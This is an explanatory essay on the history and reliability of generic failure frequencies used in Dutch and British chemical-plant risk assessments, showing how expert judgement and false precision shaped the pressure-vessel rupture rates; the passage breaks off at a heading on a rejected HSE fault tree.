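# Expert judgement behind generic failure frequencies, and false precision in risk estimates for chemical plants and AI

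## Generic failure frequencies and what they decide

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) combines the frequency of each possible accident with its consequences to give a numerical risk. Engineers apply it to nuclear power stations, chemical works and other installations whose worst accidents happen too rarely for anyone to learn their likelihood by waiting. At a chemical plant, the accident is usually a loss of containment, the escape of a hazardous substance from the equipment that holds it. Authorities consider the result when deciding whether a plant may operate and how close to it people may live.

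The frequencies in such a calculation mostly come from handbooks. A generic failure frequency is a standard rate of failure for a type of equipment, which analysts use when a plant has no adequate record of its own. Researchers who traced these rates to their sources found that several important ones rest largely on engineers' opinion, and that national handbooks disagree by wide margins. Planners have to decide how much to trust such figures. Researchers now face the same question when they estimate the dangers of advanced AI, where the record of past failures is even shorter.

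Much of the evidence comes from the Netherlands, where plants and housing stand close together because land is scarce. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history of the subject, describes a public dispute in 1975 over liquefied-gas tankers in Rotterdam harbour. Talk of vapour explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb created a demand for risk figures. These were produced by multiplying probabilities, a method that De Blois, a writer on industrial safety, had used in 1926. He multiplied a crane's 1 in 10,000 chance of sudden failure by the share of the day a worker spends under its load, ten minutes in ten hours, and got a 1 in 600,000 chance that the load hits him.

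### From a leak to a line on the map

A QRA of a chemical plant extends De Blois's sum to many accidents and many places. According to *Wat is een QRA?* (2009), an introduction for officials by the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), the analyst first picks out the installations whose contents could kill someone beyond the site boundary. The analyst then lists the loss-of-containment events for each installation, such as a small leak or the sudden release of everything in a tank, and gives each event a frequency. Software then models the outflow, the pool evaporating on the ground, the drifting cloud, and the fire or explosion if something ignites it.

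The next step converts a dose of gas or heat into a probability of death. *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessment* (Uijt de Haag and Ale, 2005), the Dutch guideline first published in 1999 and known as the Purple Book, gives a formula for each of the common toxic substances. For ammonia, the analyst computes −15.6 + ln(C² × t), where C is the concentration in milligrams per cubic metre and t is the exposure in minutes, and uses a table to convert the result into a probability. Half an hour in air containing about 5,400 milligrams of ammonia per cubic metre gives a result of 5, which means a 50% chance of death. Halving the concentration reduces the chance to about 8%. The calculation assumes the person is outdoors and unprotected.

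A cloud reaches a given spot only if the wind carries it there. The analyst therefore repeats the work for each combination of wind direction and weather (twelve directions and six weather classes in the Purple Book's sample calculation) and weights each combination by how often it occurs. That leaves one probability for each event and place, and the individual risk at a point with coordinates x and y is

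IR(x, y) = Σᵢ fᵢ × Pᵢ(x, y)

where fᵢ is the yearly frequency of event i and Pᵢ(x, y) is the probability that a person at that point dies if event i occurs. Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*, define individual risk in words as the probability that an unprotected person dies within one year from an accident with dangerous substances.

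Rates this small are easier to read in chances per million per year (cpm), where 1 cpm is a frequency of 0.000001 a year. Suppose a developer wants to build a house where the only relevant event has a frequency of 1 cpm and a 0.3 probability of killing a person at that spot if it occurs. The individual risk is 0.3 cpm. A Dutch decree of 2005 set the legal limit for housing at 1 cpm, so the developer may build. If the analyst takes the frequency from another handbook that gives a value ten times higher, the calculated risk becomes 3 cpm and the authorities must refuse the house, even though the tank, the gas and the weather are the same.

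On a map the limit is a contour, and the law forbids houses and schools inside it. (Analysts also calculate societal risk, the chance that one accident kills many people, but authorities compare that with a guide value, not a legal limit.) In an RIVM example, a hypothetical ammonia tank has its 1 cpm contour at 75 metres, its 0.1 cpm contour at 150 metres and its 0.01 cpm contour at 300 metres. If every frequency in that calculation were ten times too low, the correct 1 cpm contour would be at 150 metres, where the analyst had drawn the 0.1 cpm contour, and the zone without houses would cover four times the area. The error would not affect how far the gas can reach. In the same example, a complete release in stable night air can kill people more than 2 kilometres downwind.

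Uijt de Haag and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from five years of experience with the official Dutch method. They write that individual risk sometimes varies little over hundreds of metres, so a small change in a failure frequency can move the risk contour a long way. Because authorities treat the limit as pass-or-fail, a shift of a few metres can make an acceptable plan unacceptable.

### Why a plant cannot measure its own rate

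The tanks on one site provide too little operating experience to calculate their own failure rate, though a plant manager might reasonably prefer such a figure to a handbook average. *The major accident failure rates project*, a British-Dutch study by Bellamy, Lisbona and colleagues of whether the generic rates could be updated, divides a failure rate into two parts, the accidents in which a hazardous chemical escaped and the population of plant that could have had them. The second part gives the exposure, the amount of experience in which failures could have occurred, which is the denominator of the frequency. For vessels, the unit of exposure is the vessel-year, one vessel in service for one year. De Blois had already had trouble finding the exposure for his cranes, because nobody had figures for the "number of successful operations".

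A site with 20 pressure vessels accumulates 1,000 vessel-years in half a century. If the true rupture rate is 1 cpm, the chance of no rupture in that time is 99.9%. At 10 cpm it is 99%, and at 100 cpm it is about 90%. Fifty years without a rupture are therefore almost no help in choosing between these rates, although the choice could change the risk zones drawn around the site.

So analysts pool the experience of many plants and have to decide which plants to include. The past cases used to estimate a frequency for a new case are called its reference class. A wide class, such as every steam boiler and pressure vessel in a country, provides many vessel-years of data but includes few vessels that resemble the new tank. If analysts narrow the class to similar tanks in similar service, they soon have too little data. Uijt de Haag and colleagues report that the Dutch method uses one frequency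 for all types of pressure vessel, or relies on expert judgement, because failures are too rare to support more specific frequencies. They call the validity of the frequencies "limited" for that reason.

Generic rates can be adjusted to reduce the mismatch. Taylor's *Hazardous Materials Release and Accident Frequencies for Process Plant* (2006) sets out to determine when the Purple Book data apply, and offers factors for adjusting them to non-standard uses. *Methods for determining and processing probabilities* (Schüller, Brinkman and colleagues, 2005), a companion volume to the Purple Book, includes a procedure for updating a generic rate with a plant's own record. The procedure makes little difference for vessel rupture, since 1,000 vessel-years without a failure would barely change a starting value near 1 cpm. The standard rates do not account for the quality of a plant's management. RIVM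 explains that they apply to companies with a working safety management system, and that a company without one should fix the system rather than have the analyst raise the frequency.

### The Purple Book defaults

Uijt de Haag and Ale list three events for a pressurised storage vessel and give each a default frequency. The table shows these frequencies alongside those for vessels exposed to collisions or operating errors, and for vessels whose contents undergo a physical or chemical change.

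| Event (frequencies in cpm) | Storage vessel, default | Storage vessel, external impact or operating errors possible | Process or reactor vessel, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous release of the whole contents | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Release of the whole contents in ten minutes | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Release through a 10 mm hole | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Uijt de Haag and Ale call the first two events together catastrophic rupture. They put its frequency at 1 cpm for a storage vessel, a value that comes from a 1981 Dutch risk study. They divide this evenly between a sudden release and a release over ten minutes, because a sudden release does not always travel furthest. Other sources define "catastrophic failure" differently, so their figures are hard to compare with this one.

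The defaults apply only if corrosion, fatigue from vibration, operating errors and external impacts play no part. If the analyst cannot rule out operating errors or an external impact, the frequency of losing the whole contents rises from 1 to 11 cpm. A judgement about whether a vehicle could strike the tank can therefore matter as much as the tenfold difference between handbooks in the house example. The analyst may use a lower value for a vessel with special protection, but never less than 0.1 cpm for the two large releases combined. The assessment excludes events below 0.01 cpm.

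Representatives of industry, the competent authorities and the central government settled the Purple Book's values by consensus. The book says that many of them go back to earlier decisions, taken on "best judgement of the available information at that time". A newer manual has since taken over the book's official role for fixed installations, and it keeps the same three events for a storage tank. Gexcon, which offers the Dutch guideline books for download, notes that nobody keeps them up to date. Regulations now prescribe the method, including the failure frequencies, so a substantial revision has to follow the agreed steps in RIVM's *Framework for the adjustment of the quantitative risk assessment methodology*.

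### Judgement and false precision

In this field, expert judgement means setting a value by specialists' opinion, with or without data behind it. Uijt de Haag and Ale state that the frequencies for heat exchangers rest on expert judgement only. For pressure vessels, specialists started from surveys and judged what these implied for a storage tank. If the two values are printed in the same style, a reader cannot tell which one started from data.

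To tell them apart, one needs the number's provenance, meaning the documented sources and adjustments behind it. The Purple Book is more open about this than many handbooks would be, and most of its chapters on the calculation end with a commentary on where the values came from. In places it says that the reasoning behind a value is unknown. Examples are the frequency of 0.5 cpm for a leak at the largest connection of a road tanker and the cap of exactly 30 minutes that earlier analysts put on exposure to a toxic cloud.

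Every step can be traced in the entry for a double-containment tank, an unpressurised tank with a second container around the first. The authors start from 1 cpm for a pressure vessel and assume that a single-walled unpressurised tank ruptures ten times as often, at 10 cpm. They assume that double containment cuts this by a factor of 80, to 0.125 cpm, and that the outer container also fails in 20% of those ruptures, which gives 0.025 cpm. They assign half of that to sudden releases, which gives the published value of 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or 0.0125 cpm. Its three significant figures come from dividing round numbers, and no step after the starting value is based on a count of failed tanks.

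Anyone who read those three figures as knowledge would be misled by false precision, which is stating a number more exactly, or with less uncertainty, than its evidence allows. Precision is how finely a number is stated, and accuracy is how close it is to the truth, so a rate of 1.25 may be further from the truth than "somewhere between 0.1 and 10". Agreement between analysts does not prove accuracy either. The Dutch government prescribed one method and one software program because consultants using different tools had reached different answers. Uijt de Haag and colleagues warn that the resulting uniformity may lead users to take the outcomes as accurate and ignore their uncertainty.

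Failure frequencies involve two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse, random variation and lack of knowledge. Even if everyone knew that vessels rupture at 1 cpm, so that one rupture was expected in a million vessel-years, there would be a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. No research on the rate will remove this random variation. Not knowing whether the rate is 1 cpm or 10 cpm is a lack of knowledge, which better records could in principle reduce. A frequency printed as one number expresses the randomness of accidents but not the lack of knowledge. Dutch decisions also leave out the lack of knowledge. Uijt de Haag and Ale concede that the frequencies of storage tank failures have large uncertainties, but explain that these do not count in the decision because the legal criterion is a single number, so the result must be one too.

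A figure that rests on judgement may still be right. It may even be more accurate than one from a careful count, if the count covers old equipment that modern plants no longer use, a danger the same authors point out in historical databases. They set the rupture rate of a gas cylinder equal to that of a pressure vessel, 1 cpm, and found that this agreed well with the 0.9 cpm for explosions in a Flemish handbook of 1994. The agreement supports their judgement if the Flemish figure had independent data behind it, but gives very little support if both figures go back to the same old surveys.

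## Where the Dutch pressure-vessel figures came from

The Dutch rate of 1 cpm for the rupture of a storage vessel derives from surveys of pressure vessels, mostly steam equipment, that engineers published around 1970. The committee that supervised the Purple Book had doubts about the book's failure frequencies. Uijt de Haag and Ale wrote in the 1999 preface that newer studies had found different figures, mostly higher, for some of them, and that the committee wanted someone to go back to the original data sources.

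*Validity of the use of generetic failure frequencies in a QRA* (Beerens, Uijt de Haag and colleagues, 2003) examined the numbers. Ale was a co-author, so he and Uijt de Haag were checking figures they had published themselves in the Purple Book. *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* (Beerens, Post and Uijt de Haag, 2006) reviewed the history of the frequencies that the Netherlands uses for land-use planning and suggested how to update them. Pasman, at Delft University of Technology, covered the same history in *History of Dutch process equipment failure frequencies and the purple book* (2011).

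RIVM's *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi versie 3.2* (2009), the manual that took over the Purple Book's official role, repeats that book's values for storage vessels. Uijt de Haag and Ale copied the Purple Book's failure data from a 1994 manual of the IPO, the association of Dutch provinces, except where they indicate another source. The IPO took most of its data from the 1981 COVO study, a risk analysis of six installations in the Rijnmond area near Rotterdam. For pressure vessels, the COVO analysts cited a survey by Phillips and Warwick, another by Smith and Warwick, and a review of failure data by Bush. The table lists these steps from oldest to newest.

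| Document | Rate for the worst failure | What changed | Ground for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Warwick, 1968–69 | 70 cpm, then 20 cpm | Five of seven failures left out | Relevance to nuclear plant |
| COVO study, 1981 | 1 cpm, range 0.63–46 cpm | Published range divided by ten | No further explanation |
| IPO manual, 1994 | 1 cpm in total | Rupture split into release types | A sudden release does not always reach furthest |
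| RE-95-1, corrections to the IPO manual | 1 cpm in total | Separate 50 mm leak dropped | Double counting with connected pipes |
| Purple Book, 1999 | 0.5 + 0.5 cpm | Slower release redefined | Simplicity |
| Bevi manual, 2009 | 0.5 + 0.5 cpm | Nothing | |

### What the surveys counted

Phillips and Warwick found seven catastrophic failures in 100,300 vessel-years of experience, a rate of about 70 cpm. They were interested in nuclear plant, so they kept only the two failures relevant to it, which reduced the rate to 20 cpm. The first reduction in the chain therefore had nothing to do with the Netherlands or chemical storage.

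Whether the reduction was justified depends on why the five failures were excluded. If the design or operation of a nuclear vessel ruled out the causes of those failures, every vessel in the survey still provides experience of the remaining causes, and it is right to divide by all 100,300 vessel-years. But if the five were excluded because they were the wrong type of vessel, the vessels of that type that had not failed should have been excluded too. That would reduce the number of vessel-years and raise the rate above 20 cpm.

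An analyst who wants a rate for propane tanks would have to go through the seven failures again with propane in mind. Either of the two that mattered for a reactor might not matter for a tank, and some of the other five might well. A steam boiler is repeatedly heated and cooled and holds hot water and steam, while a storage tank mostly stands undisturbed. Some of this difference favours the tank, but that does not establish that the tank is safer by any particular factor.

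The meaning of "catastrophic" also changed between the British survey and the Purple Book. The survey uses it for the worst class of damage to the vessel, while the Purple Book uses "catastrophic rupture" for the release of the whole contents, at once or within ten minutes. A vessel can be damaged beyond repair without emptying that quickly, so a count of catastrophic damage may overstate the frequency of catastrophic rupture. This is a reasonable argument for a figure below 70 or even 20 cpm, but it does not give a reduction factor either.

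If the surveyed vessels had failed at 1 cpm, Phillips and Warwick should have expected about a tenth of a failure in 100,300 vessel-years. The chance of finding two or more, as in the trimmed record, would have been about 1 in 200, and the chance of finding seven, as in the full record, would have been negligible. So 1 cpm cannot be an estimate of how often these vessels failed. It can be the right rate for a Dutch storage tank only if the tank is about 20 times less likely to rupture than the trimmed record implies, or 70 times less likely than the full record implies.

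The other two sources do not remove the difficulty. Warwick worked on both surveys, so the 1974 survey is not a fully independent check on the first, and Bush's 1975 contribution was a review of failure data. A further survey by Smith and Warwick in 1981 did not change the Dutch rate.

### How COVO arrived at 1 cpm

The COVO study was partly a test of how risk assessment techniques performed on real installations. Its analysts worked through a large number of failure cases for each of the six installations, and every case needed a frequency. They could not have surveyed vessels afresh for each one, so a general table of failure rates was the obvious tool.

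According to the reconstruction by Beerens and colleagues and by Pasman, the analysts divided the published range of failure rates for pressure vessels by ten without further explanation. They then adopted 1 cpm as the rate of catastrophic rupture, within a range of 0.63 to 46 cpm.

The adopted value sits close to the bottom of that range. When the two ends of a range differ by a factor of 73, as these do, the ordinary average (about 23 cpm) is a poor guide to the middle because the upper end dominates it. The usual choice is the logarithmic midpoint, the value that is as many times larger than the lower end as it is smaller than the upper end. To find it, one multiplies the ends and takes the square root:

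√(0.63 × 46) ≈ 5.4 cpm

The logarithmic midpoint is thus about 5 cpm, five times the value that COVO adopted. An analyst who knew that modern storage tanks were better than the average vessel in the surveys would choose a lower value than the midpoint. But the division by ten may already have allowed for that difference, in which case choosing a value near the bottom of the range counted it twice.

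There is a plausible defence of the division. The conditions that Uijt de Haag and Ale attach to the rate of 1 cpm rule out corrosion, vibration and thermal cycling (repeated heating and cooling). Steam equipment suffers from several of these, so excluding the failures they cause must lower the rate. An engineer who knew the case histories might have thought that nine in ten failures had causes that a well-kept storage tank avoids, which would give a factor of ten.

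But the COVO analysts would have had to show a count for anyone else to check their factor of ten. The first survey had seven catastrophic failures, so a list of their causes would fit on half a page. Without that list, a reader cannot tell whether the factor should be three, ten or thirty. The conditions attached to the rate specify which causes to leave out, but not what share of the failures those causes accounted for.

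The factor of ten looks like a convention. Uijt de Haag and Ale use it for the ratio of failure frequencies between process vessels and storage vessels, between small leaks and ruptures, and between single-walled unpressurised tanks and pressure vessels. They also report it as the ratio between heavily stressed and lightly stressed hoses. Measured ratios are unlikely to all be the same round number. Engineers who say "ten times" here probably mean "clearly more, by an amount we cannot measure", which is a good judgement as long as nobody later reads it as a measurement.

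Not everyone in the COVO project accepted the rate of 1 cpm. One objection raised within the study was that it should be three times higher, at 3 cpm, which was well inside the study's own range and still below the midpoint. This disagreement between people with the same evidence is perhaps more useful than the printed range, because it shows how far apart informed opinion was on the best single value. The later manuals give the figure of 1 cpm and do not mention the higher one.

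### The fault tree for chlorine vessels

COVO also derives a figure of about 1 cpm a second way, using a fault tree. This diagram starts from an accident, here the rupture of a chlorine vessel, and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the frequency of one failure by the probability of the other when the two must coincide, and adds their frequencies when either would be enough.

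Suppose, for example, that the pressure in a vessel rises too far once in a hundred years, and the relief valve fails to open on one such occasion in a thousand. The vessel then bursts from this cause with a frequency of 0.01 × 0.001 per year, or 10 cpm. If the valve's failure probability is one in ten thousand instead, the frequency is 1 cpm. The whole tree consists of sums and products like these, so it can produce a rupture rate even when no vessel has ever ruptured.

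The COVO fault tree gave a median of 0.74 cpm, with bounds of 0.167 and 3 cpm. This median does lie near the logarithmic midpoint of its range, which is 0.71 cpm. The range is also much narrower than the one around the general figure, with ends that differ by a factor of 18 rather than 73.

The fault tree appears to support 1 cpm well, because it reaches nearly the same value without starting from boilers, but the strength of that support depends on where its inputs came from. A tree needs a frequency or a probability for every small failure at the bottom, and if specialists judged those, the output is also a judgement, built from smaller ones. That is still some improvement, because people have seen relief valves stick and can sensibly estimate how often it happens, whereas very few have seen a chlorine vessel burst.

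A fault tree tends to give low answers because it contains only the causes that its makers thought of. Both figures also came from one project. Analysts who already had 1 cpm from one source would be more likely to look for a mistake in a tree that gave 30 cpm than in one that gave 0.74. There is no evidence that anyone adjusted the COVO tree for this reason, but two results from one team deserve less weight than two from separate teams. The rate of 3 cpm proposed in the objection is exactly the tree's upper bound, so even the narrower range does not rule it out.

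The tree describes vessels for chlorine, but the Purple Book applies its default to pressurised storage vessels in general. Chlorine's toxicity gives owners a strong reason to build and inspect their vessels carefully.

### The AKZO claim

Ale, who had helped to print the figure and to trace it, gives a different account of its origin. In *The case of 10-6 and other alternative opinions*, a set of slides for a talk, Ale (2017) draws much the same chain of documents as the published histories. (The 10⁻⁶ in the title is a frequency per year, 1 cpm.) But between COVO and the surveys he places a study of chlorine at AKZO, the Dutch chemical company, with an appendix of general failure data. Beside it he writes that the value was "really an assertion by AKZO experts", based on an internal study that they never revealed.

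If he is right, the surveys provided at most background, and the figure of 1 cpm came from people at AKZO, the company whose chlorine vessels were being assessed. AKZO's engineers knew their vessels better than any outsider, but their employer had an interest in a low number.

The claim fits the account by Beerens and Pasman. In their reconstruction, published rates are divided by ten, and the COVO report does not explain why. An assertion by experts who had seen other data could account for the division. The chlorine setting also fits, because COVO's fault tree concerned chlorine vessels.

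The two accounts differ on how the figures were derived. Beerens and Pasman describe an adjustment of published survey results, supported by a fault tree, which a reader can at least partly follow. Ale describes an assertion, and nobody can examine an unpublished study. But his own earlier book, written with Uijt de Haag in 1999, supports the survey account. It says that COVO's frequencies for pressure vessels were based on the data of Phillips and Warwick, Smith and Warwick, and Bush. Both accounts could be true if the AKZO experts proposed the number and the COVO analysts cited the surveys as the nearest published evidence, but this is a guess.

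Ale is one of the people who know this history best, so his remark deserves more weight than gossip. But it is a note on a slide, written 36 years after the event, with no document behind it that others could check. The safest reading is that the published chain of sources does not account for the figure of 1 cpm, and that Ale thinks the missing part is an industrial company's opinion.

In *The case of 10-6 and other alternative opinions* he calls the number still the best guess, but says that little data ever supported it and that this has not improved in 40 years. He complains that nobody evaluated how good the experts were at setting such values. He knows of one evaluation of his own expertise, by the researchers Goossens and Cooke, but nobody ever communicated the result, and he thinks his score may well have been poor.

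### What the later manuals changed

The rate of 1 cpm stayed the same after 1981, but the events it described changed. COVO gave a single frequency for catastrophic rupture. The IPO manual of 1994 split this into several types of release, because consequence models need the speed of release as an input. The slower type was a release through a 50 mm hole or, if the vessel would take more than ten minutes to empty that way, a release lasting ten minutes.

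Uijt de Haag and Ale simplified this in 1999 to a release of the whole contents in ten minutes at a constant rate. For a large tank, the two rules give the same result. For a small vessel that would empty through a 50 mm hole in, say, four minutes, the new rule makes the outflow slower and the cloud thinner. They made the change for simplicity, not because they had new information about vessels.

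Uijt de Haag and Ale made a larger change by dropping a third event, a "serious leakage" through a 50 mm hole. Both COVO and the IPO manual had included it, with a frequency of 10 cpm, to cover the rupture of pipes attached to the vessel. Uijt de Haag and Ale removed it, citing the corrections in RE-95-1, because analysts already count pipe ruptures separately. In the vessel table alone, the frequency of releases larger than a 10 mm leak fell from 11 to 1 cpm.

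The reasoning holds up fairly well once the pipes are counted. The Purple Book gives a pipe narrower than 75 mm a rupture rate of 1 cpm per metre and sets the minimum length at 10 metres, so even the shortest pipe adds 10 cpm, the same frequency as the event that was dropped. The shortest pipe between 75 and 150 mm wide adds 3 cpm, and a wider one adds 1 cpm, although a wide pipe also lets out far more than a 50 mm hole would. An analyst who includes the pipes properly therefore misses little of the risk. But one who takes the vessel rate from one handbook and follows another in ignoring short pipes could underestimate it.

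Steps like these partly explain the confusion over what "the Dutch figure" is. Someone who copies the rate for a sudden release gets 0.5 cpm, someone who adds the rates for the two large releases gets 1 cpm, and someone using the old IPO manual may report 11 cpm. According to Ale, papers on the subject came to contain different numbers because authors made different assumptions or copied numbers incorrectly.

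None of these manuals added evidence about the rupture rate itself, as Uijt de Haag and Ale acknowledged. They had several reviews that suggested higher frequencies for some systems, and a review by Logtenberg belongs to the same debate. They decided against a revision because establishing whether the original data were valid and still applied would take an extensive investigation, which nobody had done. This was defensible, since switching to the latest review would have been no better founded, but it kept the old value in force without the validation that a new value would have needed.

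### Pasman's suggestion about risk limits

Pasman suggests that the Dutch settled on such a low failure rate and kept it because strict limits on risk encouraged optimistic rates, though he labels this as speculation.

The housing limit of 1 cpm could create pressure for a low rupture rate. If a storage vessel ruptures at 1 cpm, rupture alone cannot exceed the limit, even at the fence, and only leaks, pipes, hoses or further vessels can take the total above it. At 3 cpm, the rate that the objector within COVO wanted, rupture alone would exclude houses wherever it had more than a one in three chance of killing someone. That threshold falls to about 19% at the logarithmic midpoint and to 5% at Phillips and Warwick's 20 cpm.

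A rate of 20 cpm would have put the estimated risk above the limit at many existing houses, in a country short of land. Officials, companies and municipalities would all have had reason to prefer the lower figure. Without acting in bad faith, they would have questioned it less because it caused them no trouble.

The dates only partly fit this idea. COVO adopted 1 cpm in 1981, more than twenty years before the limit for housing became law. The legal limit therefore cannot have influenced the engineers' choice, although policy targets or discussions about them might have. The speculation better explains why the rate survived through 1994, 1999 and 2009 than how it arose.

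The other frequencies give only mixed support to the idea that strict limits pushed rates down. If that had happened generally, most of the revisions should be downward. Dropping the 50 mm leak was a downward revision on paper, but the Purple Book's rupture rate for pipes between 50 and 75 mm in diameter is nearly four times COVO's. Engineers who sincerely believed that a storage tank is far safer than a boiler would also have produced the same low vessel rate without any limit in mind. The values alone cannot settle the question, but minutes of the meetings at which the parties agreed on them might.

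### Pipework, tanks, hoses and loading arms

The unexplained division by ten was found in the figures for pressure vessels. *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* covers the failure frequencies for Dutch land-use planning as a whole, but the entries in the tables do not all have the same history. In their commentary, Uijt de Haag and Ale state a separate basis for each type of equipment, and these bases differ a good deal.

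| Equipment and event | Purple Book value | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe wider than 150 mm, rupture | 0.1 cpm per metre | COVO, compared with a 1992 formula |
| Single-walled unpressurised tank, rupture | 10 cpm | Judgement: ten times a pressure vessel |
| Pump without extra protection, worst failure | 100 cpm | COVO |
| Pressure relief device, opening | 20 cpm | Judgement only |
| Road tanker hose, rupture | 4 per million hours of use | COVO, value for a lightly stressed hose |
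| Road tanker loading arm, rupture | 0.03 per million hours of use | COVO |
| Ship's loading arm, rupture | 60 per million transhipments | Count of spills in Rotterdam, divided by judgement |

The failure rates for unpressurised storage tanks (which the handbooks call atmospheric tanks) depend most directly on the vessel figure, because most of them are multiples or fractions of it. If COVO had chosen 5 cpm for a pressure vessel, the same reasoning would have given 50 cpm for a single-walled tank. For the best-protected types, Uijt de Haag and Ale instead assume 0.01 cpm, which is also the lowest frequency at which an event must be included in the assessment. These types are full-containment tanks, whose outer container also holds the vapour, and tanks in the ground or under a mound of soil.

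The record for pipework is fuller. COVO gave rupture rates per metre per hour of 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for pipes up to 50 mm in diameter, 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for pipes up to 150 mm, and 1 × 10⁻¹¹ for anything wider. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, these rates come to 0.88, 0.26 and 0.088 cpm per metre, which the Purple Book rounds to 1, 0.3 and 0.1. The original values fall by roughly a factor of three at each step, so they look like points on an engineer's scale of magnitudes, and if they did come from a count of burst pipes, someone had rounded them heavily.

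Uijt de Haag and Ale did have something to compare them with, a 1992 formula in which the rupture rate falls steadily as the pipe gets wider:

log₁₀(ruptures per metre per year) = −(0.0064 × diameter in mm + 5.56)

The formula gives 0.30 cpm per metre at 150 mm, the same as the Purple Book's value for the middle class, and 0.069 at 250 mm, somewhat below the value for wide pipes. They agree partly because Uijt de Haag and Ale moved the boundary of the narrowest class from 50 to 75 mm to match the 1992 source. They also noticed that the formula did not agree with the graph printed beside it.

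The sources disagree more about leaks. COVO put the leak rate at 10, 20 or 30 times the rupture rate, depending on the pipe's diameter. The 1992 source implies ratios from 2.7 for a 50 mm pipe to 15.5 for a 250 mm one, if the hole measures a tenth of the pipe's diameter. The IPO manual assumed a factor of five for all pipes, which Uijt de Haag and Ale found agreed reasonably well with the 1992 data. For a pipe wider than 150 mm, COVO's figures give 2.6 leaks per million metres per year, and the Purple Book gives 0.5. Part of this gap may come from different definitions of a leak. Still, the fivefold difference between COVO and the Purple Book, which derives from it, is as large as the gap between COVO's vessel rate and the middle of its range.

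The pipe and vessel rates also share some sources. Uijt de Haag and Ale list the same two surveys, by Phillips and Warwick and by Smith and Warwick, among COVO's sources for pipework. RIVM later re-examined the generic values for natural gas piping and found no relevant leaks or ruptures in the Dutch gas industry's data. It was able to use the industry's statistics for leaks at flanges, the bolted joints between pipe sections. It also recommended better Dutch accident databases from which analysts could work out failure frequencies.

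Taylor, whose report Beerens reviewed in 2005, took a different approach to pipework. He built a model from fault trees, turned it into a checklist that an analyst can apply to a particular pipe, and added notes on how he had derived each adjustment factor. He included only the most frequent causes of failure because rarer causes are harder to quantify. Readers can trace how he derived his rates, which they cannot do for COVO's vessel figures, although not every factor was measured.

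The failure rates for hoses and loading arms also come from COVO, though from different sources than the vessel rates. COVO gave one rate for lightly stressed hoses and a rate ten times higher for heavily stressed ones, and the Purple Book uses the lower. For a depot that unloads tankers by hose for 500 hours a year, the lower rate gives a calculated rupture frequency of 0.002 a year, or 2,000 cpm, and the higher rate gives 20,000 cpm. A ruptured hose usually releases much less than a ruptured vessel, but ruptures this frequent mean that the assumption about stress could determine where the risk contour runs. That assumption has received far less attention than the vessel rate.

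The rate for the sudden failure of a pressurised road tanker is 0.5 cpm, half the total for a stationary vessel, although the tanker is exposed to vibration on the road. Uijt de Haag and Ale had to infer the reasoning from the number. They write that earlier analysts had "apparently" assumed that stronger construction more than made up for the vibration.

The spill frequencies for ships are the clearest case of figures that started from a local count. Records of spills during loading and unloading in Rotterdam harbour from 1976 to 1988 gave 670 spills per million ships handled. Analysts used judgement only to divide this total. They made the familiar assumption that leaks are ten times as common as ruptures, which gave about 600 leaks and 60 ruptures per million transhipments.

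## British and Flemish figures, and the spread between datasets

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, needs a rupture rate for pressure vessels to advise local authorities on building near hazardous plants. Its normal value for a chlorine vessel is 2 cpm, twice the COVO analysts' figure. HSE started from a later survey in the same British series and, like the COVO analysts, reduced the survey's rate about tenfold.

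Nussey tells the history in *Failure frequencies for major failures of high pressure storage vessels at COMAH sites* (2006), which compares the British data with the Dutch. (COMAH sites fall under Britain's rules on major accident hazards.) He had co-written the 1989 paper on RISKAT, the HSE risk tool that uses these rates, so he was well placed to know the history but was also writing for one side of the dispute. His account of how HSE chose its figures is useful evidence, but his verdict that they are sound calls for more caution. The parts of his review that do not help HSE's case are probably the most reliable.

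### From 42 cpm to 2 cpm

HSE's starting point was the survey that Smith and Warwick published in 1981. A summary appears in Vlaamse overheid's *Achtergrondinformatie Handboek Faalfrequenties 2009* (2009), the Flemish government's notes on the sources of its own failure rates. Smith and Warwick followed 20,000 British vessels between 1962 and 1978, which gave them 310,000 vessel-years. They found 229 failures and classed 13 of these as catastrophic:

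13 ÷ 310,000 = 0.000042 per vessel-year = 42 cpm

There were so few failures that chance alone gives a 99% confidence interval of 19 to 82 cpm. The vessels had walls thicker than 9.5 mm and worked at more than about seven times atmospheric pressure. They included steam drums, autoclaves, heat exchangers, gas-cooled nuclear reactors and an ammonia storage tank, so a chlorine tank at a waterworks would have been unusual among them.

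According to Nussey, HSE reduced the survey rate about tenfold because chlorine vessels are built and maintained to high standards. Two specialist inspectors gave separate opinions on the value, and a panel settled it in 1986. The result is still expert judgement applied to a survey of other equipment. But the procedure was better than the one behind the COVO figure, as far as that one can be reconstructed, because separate opinions can reveal a disagreement that a joint discussion would hide.

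The survey's record of causes helps show whether a factor of ten is reasonable. Cracks accounted for 216 of the 229 failures. Judging by eye, without detailed metallurgical examination, inspectors attributed 63 of the cracks to defects present before the vessel entered service, 52 to fatigue and 30 to corrosion. They could not verify the cause of another 61. Suppose high standards prevented all failures from early defects, fatigue and corrosion. The failure rate would fall by a factor of about 3 if none of the unverified cracks had these causes, and by a factor of about 13 if all of them did. A tenfold reduction is therefore possible, but it requires nearly perfect prevention and assumes that most of the unverified cracks had these causes. The 13 catastrophic failures may also have had a different mix of causes from the rest.

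In HSE's *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017), the entry for pressure vessels gives three rates of catastrophic failure: a lower value of 2 cpm, a median of 4 and an upper value of 6. The median is about a tenth of the survey rate. HSE tells its inspectors to use the lower value for a vessel that conforms to BS 5500 or an equivalent design standard, on a site that complies well with health and safety law. They should choose a higher value only if something about the site calls for it.

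This instruction may count good standards twice. If the reduction from 42 to about 4 cpm already allowed for high standards, there is no obvious reason to halve the median for a vessel built to BS 5500. The COVO analysts may have made the same mistake. HSE could answer that the reduction covered the general quality of chlorine plant and the lower value covers the best of it. Outsiders cannot check this because the paper behind the figures, which Pape wrote in 1985 for a colloquium on the siting of chlorine plants, is marked confidential.

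### A fault tree that HSE rejected

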